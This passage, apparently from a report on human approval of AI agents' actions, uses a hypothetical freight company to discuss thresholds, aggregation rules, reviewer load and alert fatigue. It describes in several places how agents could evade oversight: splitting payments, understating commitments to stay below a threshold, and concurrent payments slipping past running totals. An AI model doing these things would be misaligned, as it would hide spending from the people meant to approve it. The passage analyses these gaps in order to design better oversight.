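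The size of the excess depends on the shape of the curve and the width of the gap around the threshold. Supplier pricing can also create an excess below round numbers, since suppliers like to charge $49,900 whether or not anyone needs approval at $50,000. The best check is whether the excess moves when the threshold does. The EU's thresholds are useful for this because they aren't round numbers and they change every two years. If an excess just below €221,000 disappears in January 2026 and another appears just below €216,000, supplier pricing is a poor explanation.

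Bunching shows that people respond to a threshold, but not how. An agent may have bought fewer tyres to bring a $54,000 order down to $49,000, which is harmless or even thrifty, or it may have recorded a $54,000 commitment as $49,000. Either would produce the pattern in the table. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to compare the estimates with what the company finally paid.

Splitting shows up differently in the payment data. If agents divided 30 bills of $141,000 into three equal parts, they would add 90 payments of $47,000 and remove only 30, from around $141,000 rather than just above the $50,000 threshold. If they used parts of $20,000, there might be no visible excess near $50,000. So a smooth curve around the threshold doesn't prove that nobody is splitting payments, and an auditor also needs to look for several payments to one supplier within a few days.

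### What happened to prices and suppliers

The Czech Republic introduced thresholds below which officials could choose the firms they invited to bid. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared the distribution of contract values before and after the change and found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds. These contracts were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. This is worrying because hidden ownership makes it easy for an official to award a contract to a relative or to the official's own company. It isn't proof of corruption, since an anonymous owner may have no connection to the official and may have offered a good price.

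Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a similar case in Hungary, where buyers could avoid an open auction if they expected a contract to cost less than a certain amount. Expected values also bunched below this threshold. The extra discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors, which is stronger evidence of harm than bunching alone.

American evidence, by contrast, supports a higher threshold. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that federal contracts also bunched below the threshold for simplified procedures, but that the waste prevented by the stricter rules was modest compared with the cost of complying with them. Many of the officials who kept contracts below the threshold may have been avoiding paperwork that did little good.

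The cheapest bidder may do worse work. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (2022), examined a requirement to advertise US defence contracts above $25,000. Advertising brought in more bidders and lower prices, but also more delays and cost overruns, especially for complex purchases. An official who can choose a firm that did well last time may get better value than one who has to accept the lowest offer.

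Studies of discretion in Italian procurement have found both benefits and harm. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that discretion over public works led to the same firms winning more often, but did not make the measured results worse. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite and colleagues, 2021) found that when Italy extended discretion to larger contracts in 2011, more work went to politically connected firms and the winners were less productive.

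Discretion helps when officials know more than the rules take into account and want a good result, but does damage when they want to help a friend, which may explain the disagreement. The size of the excess below a threshold can't show which is happening, because both conscientious and corrupt officials have reasons to avoid a slow procedure.

Comparing prices just above and just below the threshold doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler procedure either, because officials have chosen which contracts fall on each side. If they mostly keep contracts with trusted suppliers below the threshold, those contracts may turn out well because of the suppliers rather than the procedure. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a change in the threshold that those officials did not choose.

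The freight company could run this kind of test. If agents keep many orders just below $50,000, the owners could lower the threshold to $40,000 at a random half of the depots for three months, then compare what the two groups pay for the same goods. If review saves less than it costs, raising the threshold might be the better response to bunching.

### Mergers below the notification threshold

Merger control is more like a human-approval rule than cash reporting is, because companies have to wait before completing the deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the US competition authorities and usually wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate. The main threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. Smaller mergers can still be illegal, but the authorities have to learn of them some other way.

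In 2001 the United States raised the size threshold for merger notification from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the mergers that no longer needed notification with those that still did. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among exempt deals, but not among those that still needed notification. Companies had apparently been avoiding some mergers because they expected officials to see them.

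Wollmann later studied kidney dialysis clinics in *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020). When an acquisition would have given one owner control of a local market, the authorities usually stopped it if the companies had to notify them, and almost never did if the deal was exempt. Patients at the clinics in exempt deals had worse results, including more time in hospital. Each purchase was small by national standards, but a patient who needs dialysis three times a week and can't travel far may depend on the local clinic.

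Other companies adjust the deal to fit the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that made it easier to assign the deal a lower value. For instance, a buyer might pay less for the company and more for its founder's future advice. Afterwards, the buyers and their competitors had higher profit margins and product prices, which suggests that at least some of these deals weakened competition.

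Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found a similar pattern in the drug industry in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). Purchases of firms whose experimental drugs overlapped with the buyer's own products clustered just below the threshold, and buyers were less likely to continue developing overlapping drugs. A firm with one unfinished drug may sell for a low price because nobody knows yet whether the drug will work, so the price is a poor measure of what patients could lose.

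American law partly addresses these adjustments. If companies use a device to avoid notification, the authorities can disregard it and apply the threshold to the substance of the deal. A buyer also has to count shares it already holds in the target, so it can't stay below the threshold just by buying the company in small stages. The second rule is easier to automate because it requires only a record of earlier purchases.

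Wollmann's results also show why counting refusals is a poor way to judge an approval threshold. Suppose the freight company's approvers refuse only one payment a month between $50,000 and $100,000. Raising the threshold to $100,000 could still let through ten bad payments a month if managers have been telling agents not to propose doubtful deals that a person would see. The owners would do better to raise the threshold for a trial period and have someone read a sample of the newly exempt payments afterwards.

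## Which actions count as one decision

An approval threshold applies to a decision, but an AI agent's records list only actions. When the freight company moves into chilled storage, its agents sign a lease, order equipment and send a few hundred messages, and no single action is obviously the decision. Each action may cost less than $50,000 even if the project costs far more. Coding agents often request approval for very small actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. One task can therefore produce dozens of requests without showing the user their combined effect.

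Banks add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, and public buyers in the EU add up contracts of the same type over a year. This works because deposits and contracts are fairly easy to classify. In other fields, courts have had to decide whether several steps were one transaction, and they have used conflicting tests.

### Three tests from American tax law

Company owners who sell their shares for cash owe tax on the gain at once, but they can often postpone it by swapping their shares for the buyer's shares instead. Owners who want both the cash and the delay might swap first and sell the new shares later. Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court can treat the swap and the later sale as one cash sale.

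Courts use three versions of the doctrine, which the U.S. Tax Court set out in *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987):

- **Binding commitment:** the steps are one transaction if the parties already had a legal obligation to take the later step when they took the first.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the steps are one transaction if some would have been fruitless without the others.
- **End result:** the steps are one transaction if the parties intended from the outset to reach the final result through them.

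The binding-commitment test is the narrowest and most predictable, but people can avoid it by not signing a contract for the later step in advance. One court warned that the doctrine would be a "dead letter" if it covered only steps the parties were bound to take. Courts have seldom applied the binding-commitment test, according to The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine*. The end-result test is the broadest, but a court has to work out what people intended years earlier.

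Whether two steps count as one transaction can depend on what the parties intended. In 1973, McDonald's acquired restaurants from a group who wanted cash but accepted shares, on the understanding that they could soon sell them to the public. They sold the shares six months later. An appeals court treated the acquisition and the sale as one transaction because the group would not have agreed to the acquisition without assurances that they could sell.

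The Penrod family swapped its restaurants for McDonald's shares in May 1975 and sold 90% of the shares in January 1976. The Tax Court treated these steps as separate. Jack Penrod, who led the family's negotiations, had never asked for cash. In October 1975 his representative told a bank that he would keep about $2 million of the shares. The family seems to have changed its mind as the share price rose and its relations with McDonald's worsened.

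A court also has to decide when the plan began. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the lower court had looked at what the taxpayer intended in 2011, when the disputed payment took place. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the end-result test concerns intention "from the outset". The two sides still disagreed about whether the outset was in 2006–07 or 2011. This question is harder to answer for an AI agent that revises its plan every few minutes.

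### Divided projects and sales in stages

American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A developer could try to avoid a full study by dividing a project into parts that each look harmless. A former federal rule, quoted in *So What*, prohibited avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts". Guidance from the disaster agency FEMA, *Defining the Full Scope of the Federal "Action"*, treats actions as connected if, for example, one triggers the other or it would be unwise to take one alone.

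The federal energy regulator, FERC, broke this principle when it reviewed one of four upgrades to the same pipeline separately from the others, according to Midpage's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC*. The court found the upgrades connected because they overlapped in time, had no logical end points and were not substantially independent, even though each had its own contracts and added its own capacity. Nobody has to prove a secret plan under this test, because it depends on how the parts fit together.

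The law on environmental review has since narrowed. A 2025 Supreme Court decision freed agencies from analysing the effects of "separate projects" outside their authority (Paterson, *After Cumulative Effects*, 2026). Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) objects that negligence law has long held people responsible for later actions they could foresee. The government-wide review rules are also gone (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026), and agencies now set their own procedures. In June 2026 FERC said it would curtail its reviews of cumulative effects (Anchondo and Farah, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, 2026). If agencies can ignore separate projects, it matters even more where one project ends and another begins.

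Companies that dispose of their assets in stages raise a similar problem for lenders. Bond contracts often forbid a borrower to transfer "substantially all" of its assets unless the buyer takes over the debt. Between 2004 and 2011, Liberty Media distributed or proposed to distribute to its shareholders businesses worth 19%, 10%, 23% and 15% of its 2004 assets. Bondholders argued that these were one disposal of 67%. In *Liberty Media Corporation v. The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company* (2011), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to add them together because each distribution had its own business reason and the company had no overall plan to strip out its assets.

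The court contrasted this with UV Industries, which decided to liquidate in 1979 before it had found buyers for everything. UV argued that its last buyer had acquired "all" its assets by buying everything that remained. The judges in that case compared the last sale with what UV had owned when it adopted the plan, and found that the sale covered only 51% of those assets. So steps can belong to one plan even if nobody has worked out the details when the plan is adopted.

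Another court treated asset sales by a company called Dexter as separate, although its board approved two of them on the same day and meant to dispose of nearly everything. The Delaware judge admitted he struggled to reconcile that result with the one in UV's case. Lenders who want more certainty can write a stricter contract. The Delaware Supreme Court's *The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company v. Liberty Media Corporation* (2011) cites a model clause under which each transfer is assessed "together with all prior" ones, without proof that they were part of a plan.

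Stock exchanges have used fixed rules to decide which transactions to count together. Euronext Dublin's *Aggregation of Transactions* (2020) requires companies to add up transactions from the past 12 months if they involve the same people or their families, concern one particular business, or together lead the company into a new principal activity.

### The chilled warehouse under each test

Suppose the freight company's agents take these five steps, each below the $50,000 threshold.

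| Month | Step | Cost | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lease an empty warehouse | $40,000 | Begins the plan |
| January | Install sprinklers | $8,000 | The lease requires them |
| February | Buy refrigeration built for the warehouse | $45,000 | The lease and the equipment are useless without each other |
| March | Buy two refrigerated trailers | $42,000 | In the January plan, but useful on other routes |
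| October | Lease a second warehouse in another city | $40,000 | An agent suggests it after the first one fills up |

The tests give four different totals.

| Test | Steps that form one decision | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Lease and sprinklers | $48,000 |
| Mutual interdependence | Lease, sprinklers and refrigeration | $93,000 |
| Environmental review | Probably the same three | $93,000 |
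| End result | The first four | $135,000 |
| Sales in stages | The first four, plus the second warehouse if the January plan was to build a network | $135,000 or $175,000 |
| Euronext Dublin's rule | All five, if chilled storage becomes a principal activity | $175,000 |

Only the binding-commitment test would let the whole project go ahead without approval, but the other tests can still trigger approval too late. Under the interdependence test, the total passes $50,000 when an agent orders the refrigeration in February, after the company has signed the lease. A court can look back at all the steps, but an approval rule has to work when only some of them have happened.

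### An aggregation rule for agents

An aggregation rule adds related actions together before comparing them with a threshold. For agents, it should depend on connections that software can check, not on intention. The freight company could calculate:

*running total = this payment + every payment in the past 30 days, by any agent, that shares its purpose, counterparty or beneficiary and that no person has approved*

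The counterparty is whoever the company deals with, and the beneficiary is whoever ultimately receives the money. The software keeps a separate total for each connection and holds the payment if any total reaches $50,000.

Suppose four suppliers have the same owner, and three agents each pay $9,000 to each supplier within 30 days. The 12 payments total $108,000.

| What the software adds together | Highest total | First payment held |
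|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9,000 | None |
| Payments by the same agent | $36,000 | None |
| Payments to the same supplier | $27,000 | None |
| Payments by all agents to the same owner | $108,000 | The sixth |

After five payments the total is $45,000, so the sixth would bring it to $54,000 and has to wait for approval. The approver should see all six, because a $9,000 invoice looks ordinary on its own. If the approver agrees, the total restarts from zero and the software next holds the twelfth payment. If it didn't restart, every payment from the sixth onwards would wait, and the approver would get seven requests over the twelve payments instead of two. The approver could also approve the whole series up to $108,000 and get only one request.

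The rule can't recover the first five payments, but it limits how much related spending can happen without review. The owners should set the threshold accordingly.

### Windows, groups and harms without a price

A short window misses payments that add up slowly. If the 12 payments are evenly spread, no seven-day period contains more than three of them, or $27,000. Even the 30-day window would miss a supplier that gets $45,000 every five weeks, or about $470,000 a year. The company could add a 12-month total with a $200,000 threshold, which would hold the supplier's fifth payment for approval.

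If the threshold is a percentage of the company's size, someone also has to decide when to measure that size. The FCA tells listed companies to add the percentages calculated at the time of each transaction. A purchase worth 15% of the company in January and another worth 12% in May therefore count as 27%, even if the company grew in between.

Defining a purpose too broadly groups unrelated actions together. Suppose agents order 40 truck repairs a day at $1,000 each. If the purpose is "vehicle maintenance", an approver gets four requests in a five-day week, each covering 50 mostly unrelated repairs. If the purpose is keeping one particular truck on the road, the approver gets a request only when repairs to that truck reach $50,000 in a month, which the owners would probably want to know about.

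A shared counterparty can also be misleading. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer had separate options on three parcels of land and could exercise any of them, depending on how much money Congress provided. The court did not treat the sales as interdependent, but the freight company's rule would add them together. Adding them together seems acceptable for an approval rule, since a needless review is a much smaller burden than a tax bill. However, the software should not chain connections. Otherwise, if one payment shares a purpose with a second, and the second shares a supplier with a third, almost everything the company does could become one decision.

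Some harms can't be added up in dollars, so the company could count people instead, and require approval when agents have reported three drivers from the same haulier within a month. When an agent's permissions change, the software should examine everything the agent could do after the change, rather than count the changes. Letting an agent register new suppliers may be harmless, and so may letting it pay suppliers, but an agent with both permissions can pay a supplier that nobody else has checked.

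### Approving a plan instead of its steps

The owners could have avoided the late approval in February by asking for the warehouse plan in January. They would have seen the full $135,000 before the company signed anything, and one request would have replaced several. An approver can also learn from a plan what the steps are for, which is hard to work out from a lease or an invoice.

But people change plans while carrying them out, often for good reasons. Liberty Media planned to split off its Starz television business along with its stake in the broadcaster DirecTV, but kept Starz because it thought DirecTV was undervaluing the business. In November 1975 the Penrods wanted to sell about 60,000 McDonald's shares, and by December they had decided to sell over 96,000. Agents would be asking constantly if every change needed new approval, but if no change did, approving a plan would mean approving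 whatever the agent later decided to do.

An approved plan should therefore state its steps, suppliers, maximum cost and end date. The owners might allow the chilled warehouse to cost up to $148,500, which is 10% more than planned. An agent could then pay an extra $5,000 for refrigeration without asking, but would need approval for the second warehouse. The software should compare each revision with the version that a person last approved, as it should with gradual rises in a payment limit.

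An approval should depend on the reason for the plan as well as its budget. Suppose the warehouse is for one food producer, who cancels in late January. Buying the refrigeration would still match the approved plan, but the company would be spending $45,000 on a building it no longer needs. The plan should list the few facts it depends on, and if one of those facts changes, the remaining steps should wait for a person to approve them. Some steps, such as paying into a new bank account, should need their own approval even when the plan includes them.

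### Identities, shared records and random review

None of this works unless the software can track what all the agents are doing. In a report on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. They also call for infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. The freight company's rule adds payments across all agents, so it can total them without identifying which agent made each one. But an approver who finds something wrong needs that information, so an agent that restarts under a new name should keep its old history.

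Reliable information about suppliers matters just as much, because the rule would have missed the 12 payments if the company hadn't known that the four suppliers had the same owner. The purpose of a payment, like its amount, should come from an approved document where possible.

The agents also need one shared record that updates before money leaves the account. Suppose the running total is $36,000 and two agents check it at the same moment, each before paying $9,000. Each calculates a new total of $45,000 and pays, so the real total reaches $54,000 without a request for approval. The software can prevent this by reserving the first agent's $9,000 before it answers the second.

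People reviewing a random sample of payments can find connections that the owners didn't think to include in the rule. The freight company makes 860 payments and commitments a day between $5,000 and $50,000. If people read a random 5% of them, or 43 a day, they have a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 related payments. If the pattern continues for three months, with 36 payments, the chance rises to 84%. The reviewer should see other recent payments with the same purpose, supplier or owner, and be able to search more widely, because the software may not track the connection that the rule missed.

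## How many decisions people can review

Requests for approval and random samples of finished payments take up the same few people's time. The freight company's five approvers work eight hours a day, but breaks, meetings and questions from colleagues leave each with perhaps six hours for reviews. If a review takes six minutes on average, together they can do 300 a day. An approval rule that requires more than that can't be followed as written, however well it defines "high-consequence".

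### Load and waiting times

Load compares the work that arrives with the time people have for it:

*load = decisions per day × minutes per decision ÷ minutes available per day*

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million by AI agents appeared to be irreversible. If the freight company had the same share of irreversible actions and required approval for all of them, its approvers would get 400 requests a day. Reviewing those would take 2,400 minutes, and the approvers have 1,800 available, so their load would be 1.33.

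When load is above one, the queue grows without limit. The approvers would leave 100 requests unread every day. After 20 working days the backlog would be 2,000, and a new request would wait almost seven days for an answer.

A load slightly below one also causes long waits, because requests arrive unevenly. An approver with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save those minutes for a rush at noon. *Queue & AI* uses a standard formula for the average wait, which for a team of approvers becomes:

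*average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time ÷ number of approvers*

Here *v* measures how much review times vary. It is the square of their standard deviation divided by the square of their average. The formula treats the five approvers as one person who works five times as fast, which is a simplification. If *v* is 1, the long-run averages are:

| Requests per day | Load | Average wait |
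|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.50 | 1 minute |
| 240 | 0.80 | 5 minutes |
| 270 | 0.90 | 11 minutes |
| 285 | 0.95 | 23 minutes |
| 297 | 0.99 | 2 hours |

Adding the last 12 requests a day makes the wait five times as long. Waits grow further when review times vary more. If nine requests in ten took two minutes to review and the tenth took 42, the average would still be six minutes, but every wait in the table would be two and a half times as long. Agents also keep working at night, when nobody reviews their requests.

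A load of about 0.8 therefore seems a sensible target. The $5,000 threshold sends 900 requests a day, a load of 3. The $50,000 threshold with a model judge sends 246, a load of 0.82. Also reading 43 randomly chosen payments a day would raise the load to 0.96, but no agent is waiting for those, so approvers can read them when the queue is empty.

### Changing the trigger, the staff or the time per review

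If the company starts by requiring approval for every irreversible action, it can change the load in several ways.

| Arrangement | Requests per day | Possible reviews per day | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every irreversible action, five approvers, six minutes each | 400 | 300 | 1.33 |
| The same, *or* any action that widens an agent's permissions | 430 | 300 | 1.43 |
| Irreversible *and* either affecting an outsider or worth over $1,000 | 200 | 300 | 0.67 |
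| Every irreversible action, seven approvers | 400 | 420 | 0.95 |
| Every irreversible action, four minutes each | 400 | 450 | 0.89 |

The third row assumes that half the irreversible actions meet the extra condition. Adding a second criterion reduces reviewers' load only if an action has to meet both. The second row adds 30 requests, but these are about permissions and may be more worth reviewing than 30 about routine emails.

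Shorter reviews would let people review more decisions, but the reviews may be worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices that examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that these patents were less likely to be valid. The company could save time more safely by putting the contract, the payment history and the supplier's details on one screen, so that approvers don't have to look for them.

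Hiring more reviewers works, but steady growth in the agents' activity can overtake it. Naito shows that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. With 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. The freight company's load of 0.82 would exceed 1 in about nine months at that rate, or in 17 months if growth were 15%. Naito is mainly concerned with institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit, whereas the freight company can control its load because it decides how many agents to run.

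### Thresholds and uneven payments

A higher threshold reduces the load, but what it stops catching depends on how payments vary in size. Most organizations make many small payments and a few very large ones. The Pareto distribution is a common model of this pattern. If a threshold is *k* times the smallest payment and the distribution has exponent *a*, then:

*share of payments caught = 1 ÷ k^a*

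*share of money caught = 1 ÷ k^(a − 1)*

Suppose agents make 10,000 payments, the smallest is $100 and the exponent is 1.5. The payments average $300 and total $3 million.

| Threshold | Payments caught | Share of payments | Money caught | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | $300,000 | 10% |
| $1,000 | 316 | 3% | $949,000 | 32% |
| $156 | 5,120 | 51% | $2,400,000 | 80% |

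The first ten reviews cover $30,000 each. Lowering the threshold from $10,000 to $1,000 adds 306 reviews that cover about $2,100 each, so it makes sense to start with the largest payments. But even the $1,000 threshold leaves two thirds of the money unchecked, and reviewers would have to read half the payments to cover most of it. A high threshold protects against a single very large loss, but automatic checks and sampling work better for errors that affect thousands of small payments.

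The share of money that a threshold catches depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.1, a threshold of ten times the smallest payment catches 8% of payments and 79% of the money. A company can estimate its own exponent by counting payments above two thresholds. The freight company has 900 payments a day of $5,000 or more and 40 of $50,000 or more, which suggests an exponent of about 1.35. By that estimate, the 40 largest contain about 45% of the money in all 900. These figures don't measure mistakes, which may be more common in small payments to new suppliers than in large ones to old suppliers.

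### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

The 0.8% figure comes from one of the first large measurements of how people oversee AI agents. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models. It then used its Claude model to label each call based on the surrounding instructions and conversation.

About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The 0.8% that appeared irreversible included emailing a customer.

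A person who is involved in an agent's work doesn't necessarily approve anything. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled work as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was, for example when an agent was only analysing a message somebody had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could still miss some oversight, because a customer may review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't see.

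People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

The 0.8% is probably too low for a freight company. Software engineering accounted for almost half the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Agents that make long series of small edits also contribute more calls than agents that finish a job in two steps. The study covers only one provider's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. It labelled calls one at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps that are harmless individually. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. If 2% of the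 freight company's actions were irreversible, its approvers would get 1,000 requests a day and the load would be 3.3.

Anthropic also studied whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, where it could follow users over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

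Anthropic explains both trends by saying that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That fits the data, but there are other possible reasons. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may approve actions only because they haven't changed the settings. Experienced users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So most interruptions may have little to do with preventing serious harm.

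Anthropic argues from these results that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This seems right for most coding, where people can test the result and undo it. It is less persuasive for payments and emails, which an agent can send before anyone watching can interrupt.

### A company whose agents outwork its staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, agents that Anthropic employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

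Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

Just reading what the agents write would take far more time than most employees have. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long it would take to read one week of an average employee's agent output at 250 words a minute.

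| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. Reviewers don't need to read everything, since much of it is intermediate work and software can test code. But in finance, where tests are harder to write, the reading alone would take more than a working week.

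The 80% figure is weaker evidence of a shortage. An agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours, even if nobody was overworked. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little. Anthropic sells these agents and hires people who are keen to use them, so other companies may reach this point later or not at all.

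One of the engineers' complaints was that agents asked for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. If the freight company's approvers answer requests in order of arrival, a forged change of bank details may wait behind 50 messages about late trucks.

### Ways to spend the available time

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes reviewers' attention as limited, so every routine approval request takes time that they may need for a dangerous one. In Turan's simulation, which assumes that reviewers get less reliable as requests pile up, the safest policy sent only 64–72% of actions to people.

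Approvers should rank requests by the expected loss that review prevents per minute. Suppose reviewing a contract takes an hour and saves $900 on average, while checking a change of bank details takes six minutes and saves $200. An approver could check ten bank changes in an hour and save $2,000, so those should come first even though each one saves less.

Ranking depends on knowing which actions are likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review takes six minutes, the difference over 1,000 tasks is almost ten hours. A company choosing between systems should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how often it is right.

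If load is above one, the requests at the bottom of a ranking never get an answer. The rule needs a default for them, as it does for requests that arrive when no approver is reachable. Decisions that the owners want to make themselves, such as closing a depot, shouldn't be in the ranking.

Sampling covers the actions that nobody has flagged. If 1% of routine actions are wrong and approvers read 60 random ones a day, they have a 45% chance of finding a mistake on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. For an error that affects one action in 10,000, the chance of finding it within five days is only 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults and measure how reliable the agents are, but a poor way to stop a rare disaster.

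In batch review, a person considers similar requests together. Fifty refunds for the same damaged shipment might take half an hour to review as a group but five hours separately. The reviewer can also spot patterns, such as several refunds going to one bank account. However, the reviewer can miss one bad request among 49 good ones, and if requests arrive at ten an hour, the first waits almost five hours for the batch to fill. Software could show the reviewer which refunds differ most from the others.

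Reviewing an action afterwards takes as long as reviewing it beforehand, but it doesn't hold up the agent, and people can do it when they are less busy. Later review suits actions that the company can still undo when the review happens, such as a haulage booking that it has 24 hours to cancel.

AI can help reviewers by summarizing evidence, checking invoices or sorting requests by urgency. Some Anthropic employees already use one agent to sort other agents' requests. The test in *Queue & AI* is whether AI reduces total human time, including time spent later fixing mistakes. Suppose an AI summary cuts a review from six minutes to three, but one summary in 20 leads to an extra mistake that takes 90 minutes to fix. The average is 3 + 90 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes, which is longer than the six minutes a review takes without AI. If only one summary in 50 leads to such a mistake, the average is 4.8 minutes.

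Even when AI reduces the average time per task, occasional long repairs can lengthen the queue. In one of the paper's examples, the average falls from 60 minutes to 51, but tasks wait longer than they did without AI unless the team's original load was above about 0.76. Naito adds that an AI checker can also be wrong, so somebody has to check it, and a person who approves work by relying on an unchecked AI hasn't reviewed that work. This is a strong objection to letting AI give the final approval on serious decisions, but a weaker one to using AI to find the relevant page of a contract for an approver to read.

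The freight company could combine these methods and still keep its load at 0.8, which allows 240 reviews a day. It might reserve 95 for the large payments, wider permissions and deletions on its fixed list, 100 for the other requests with the highest expected savings per minute, and 45 for random samples. Reviewers would use the remaining time to handle busy hours and difficult cases.

### Should the stakes determine the capacity?

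Setting the trigger to match the available staff can seem backwards. If 400 decisions a day are serious enough to need a person and staff have time for only 300, the other 100 still need one. The company chose to employ five approvers and could employ more. If reviewing those 100 decisions would prevent an average loss of $50 each, not reviewing them costs $1.25 million a year, which would pay for several more approvers. The case for hiring is even stronger when the losses fall on outsiders, because the company saves on salaries while other people bear the risk.

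*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the organization should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The report also suggests tracking how long requests wait and how quickly people approve them, so that managers notice an overload before something goes wrong.

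The objection is right about planning. The stakes should determine how many approvers a company hires and how fast its agents may work. For example, if the company insists on approving all its irreversible actions, has only five approvers and wants a load of 0.8, its agents can take 30,000 actions a day, not 50,000. But new approvers need training, and some decisions need an engineer or a lawyer who is hard to find. Until they arrive, the company has to choose which requests to read first.

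## Alert fatigue and approval without scrutiny

An approver with enough time to review a request may still not examine it. Attention drops as requests pile up, a problem known as alert fatigue, and also when nearly every request turns out to be fine. An approver who does read a request may trust the agent over their own judgment, which is called automation bias. As a result, approvers may rubber-stamp requests or conduct reviews that look careful but only repeat the agent's conclusions. Sending fewer requests helps with fatigue but not with automation bias.

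### Drug warnings in hospitals

Hospital software has for decades warned doctors about risky prescriptions, such as a drug that may interact with another. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49–96% of these warnings. A later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020), found a range of 46–96%.

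Repetition makes people less responsive. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders cut acceptance by about two thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. The freight company could therefore merge repeated requests, so that one late truck doesn't produce five separate questions about refunds.

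Many overrides are sensible, for example when a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, 29% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending partly on the type of warning. This makes it hard to measure alert fatigue separately from sensible overriding. Doctors who get the most warnings often also get the largest number of useless ones, so they may have reasonably learned to ignore them.

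### When real problems are rare

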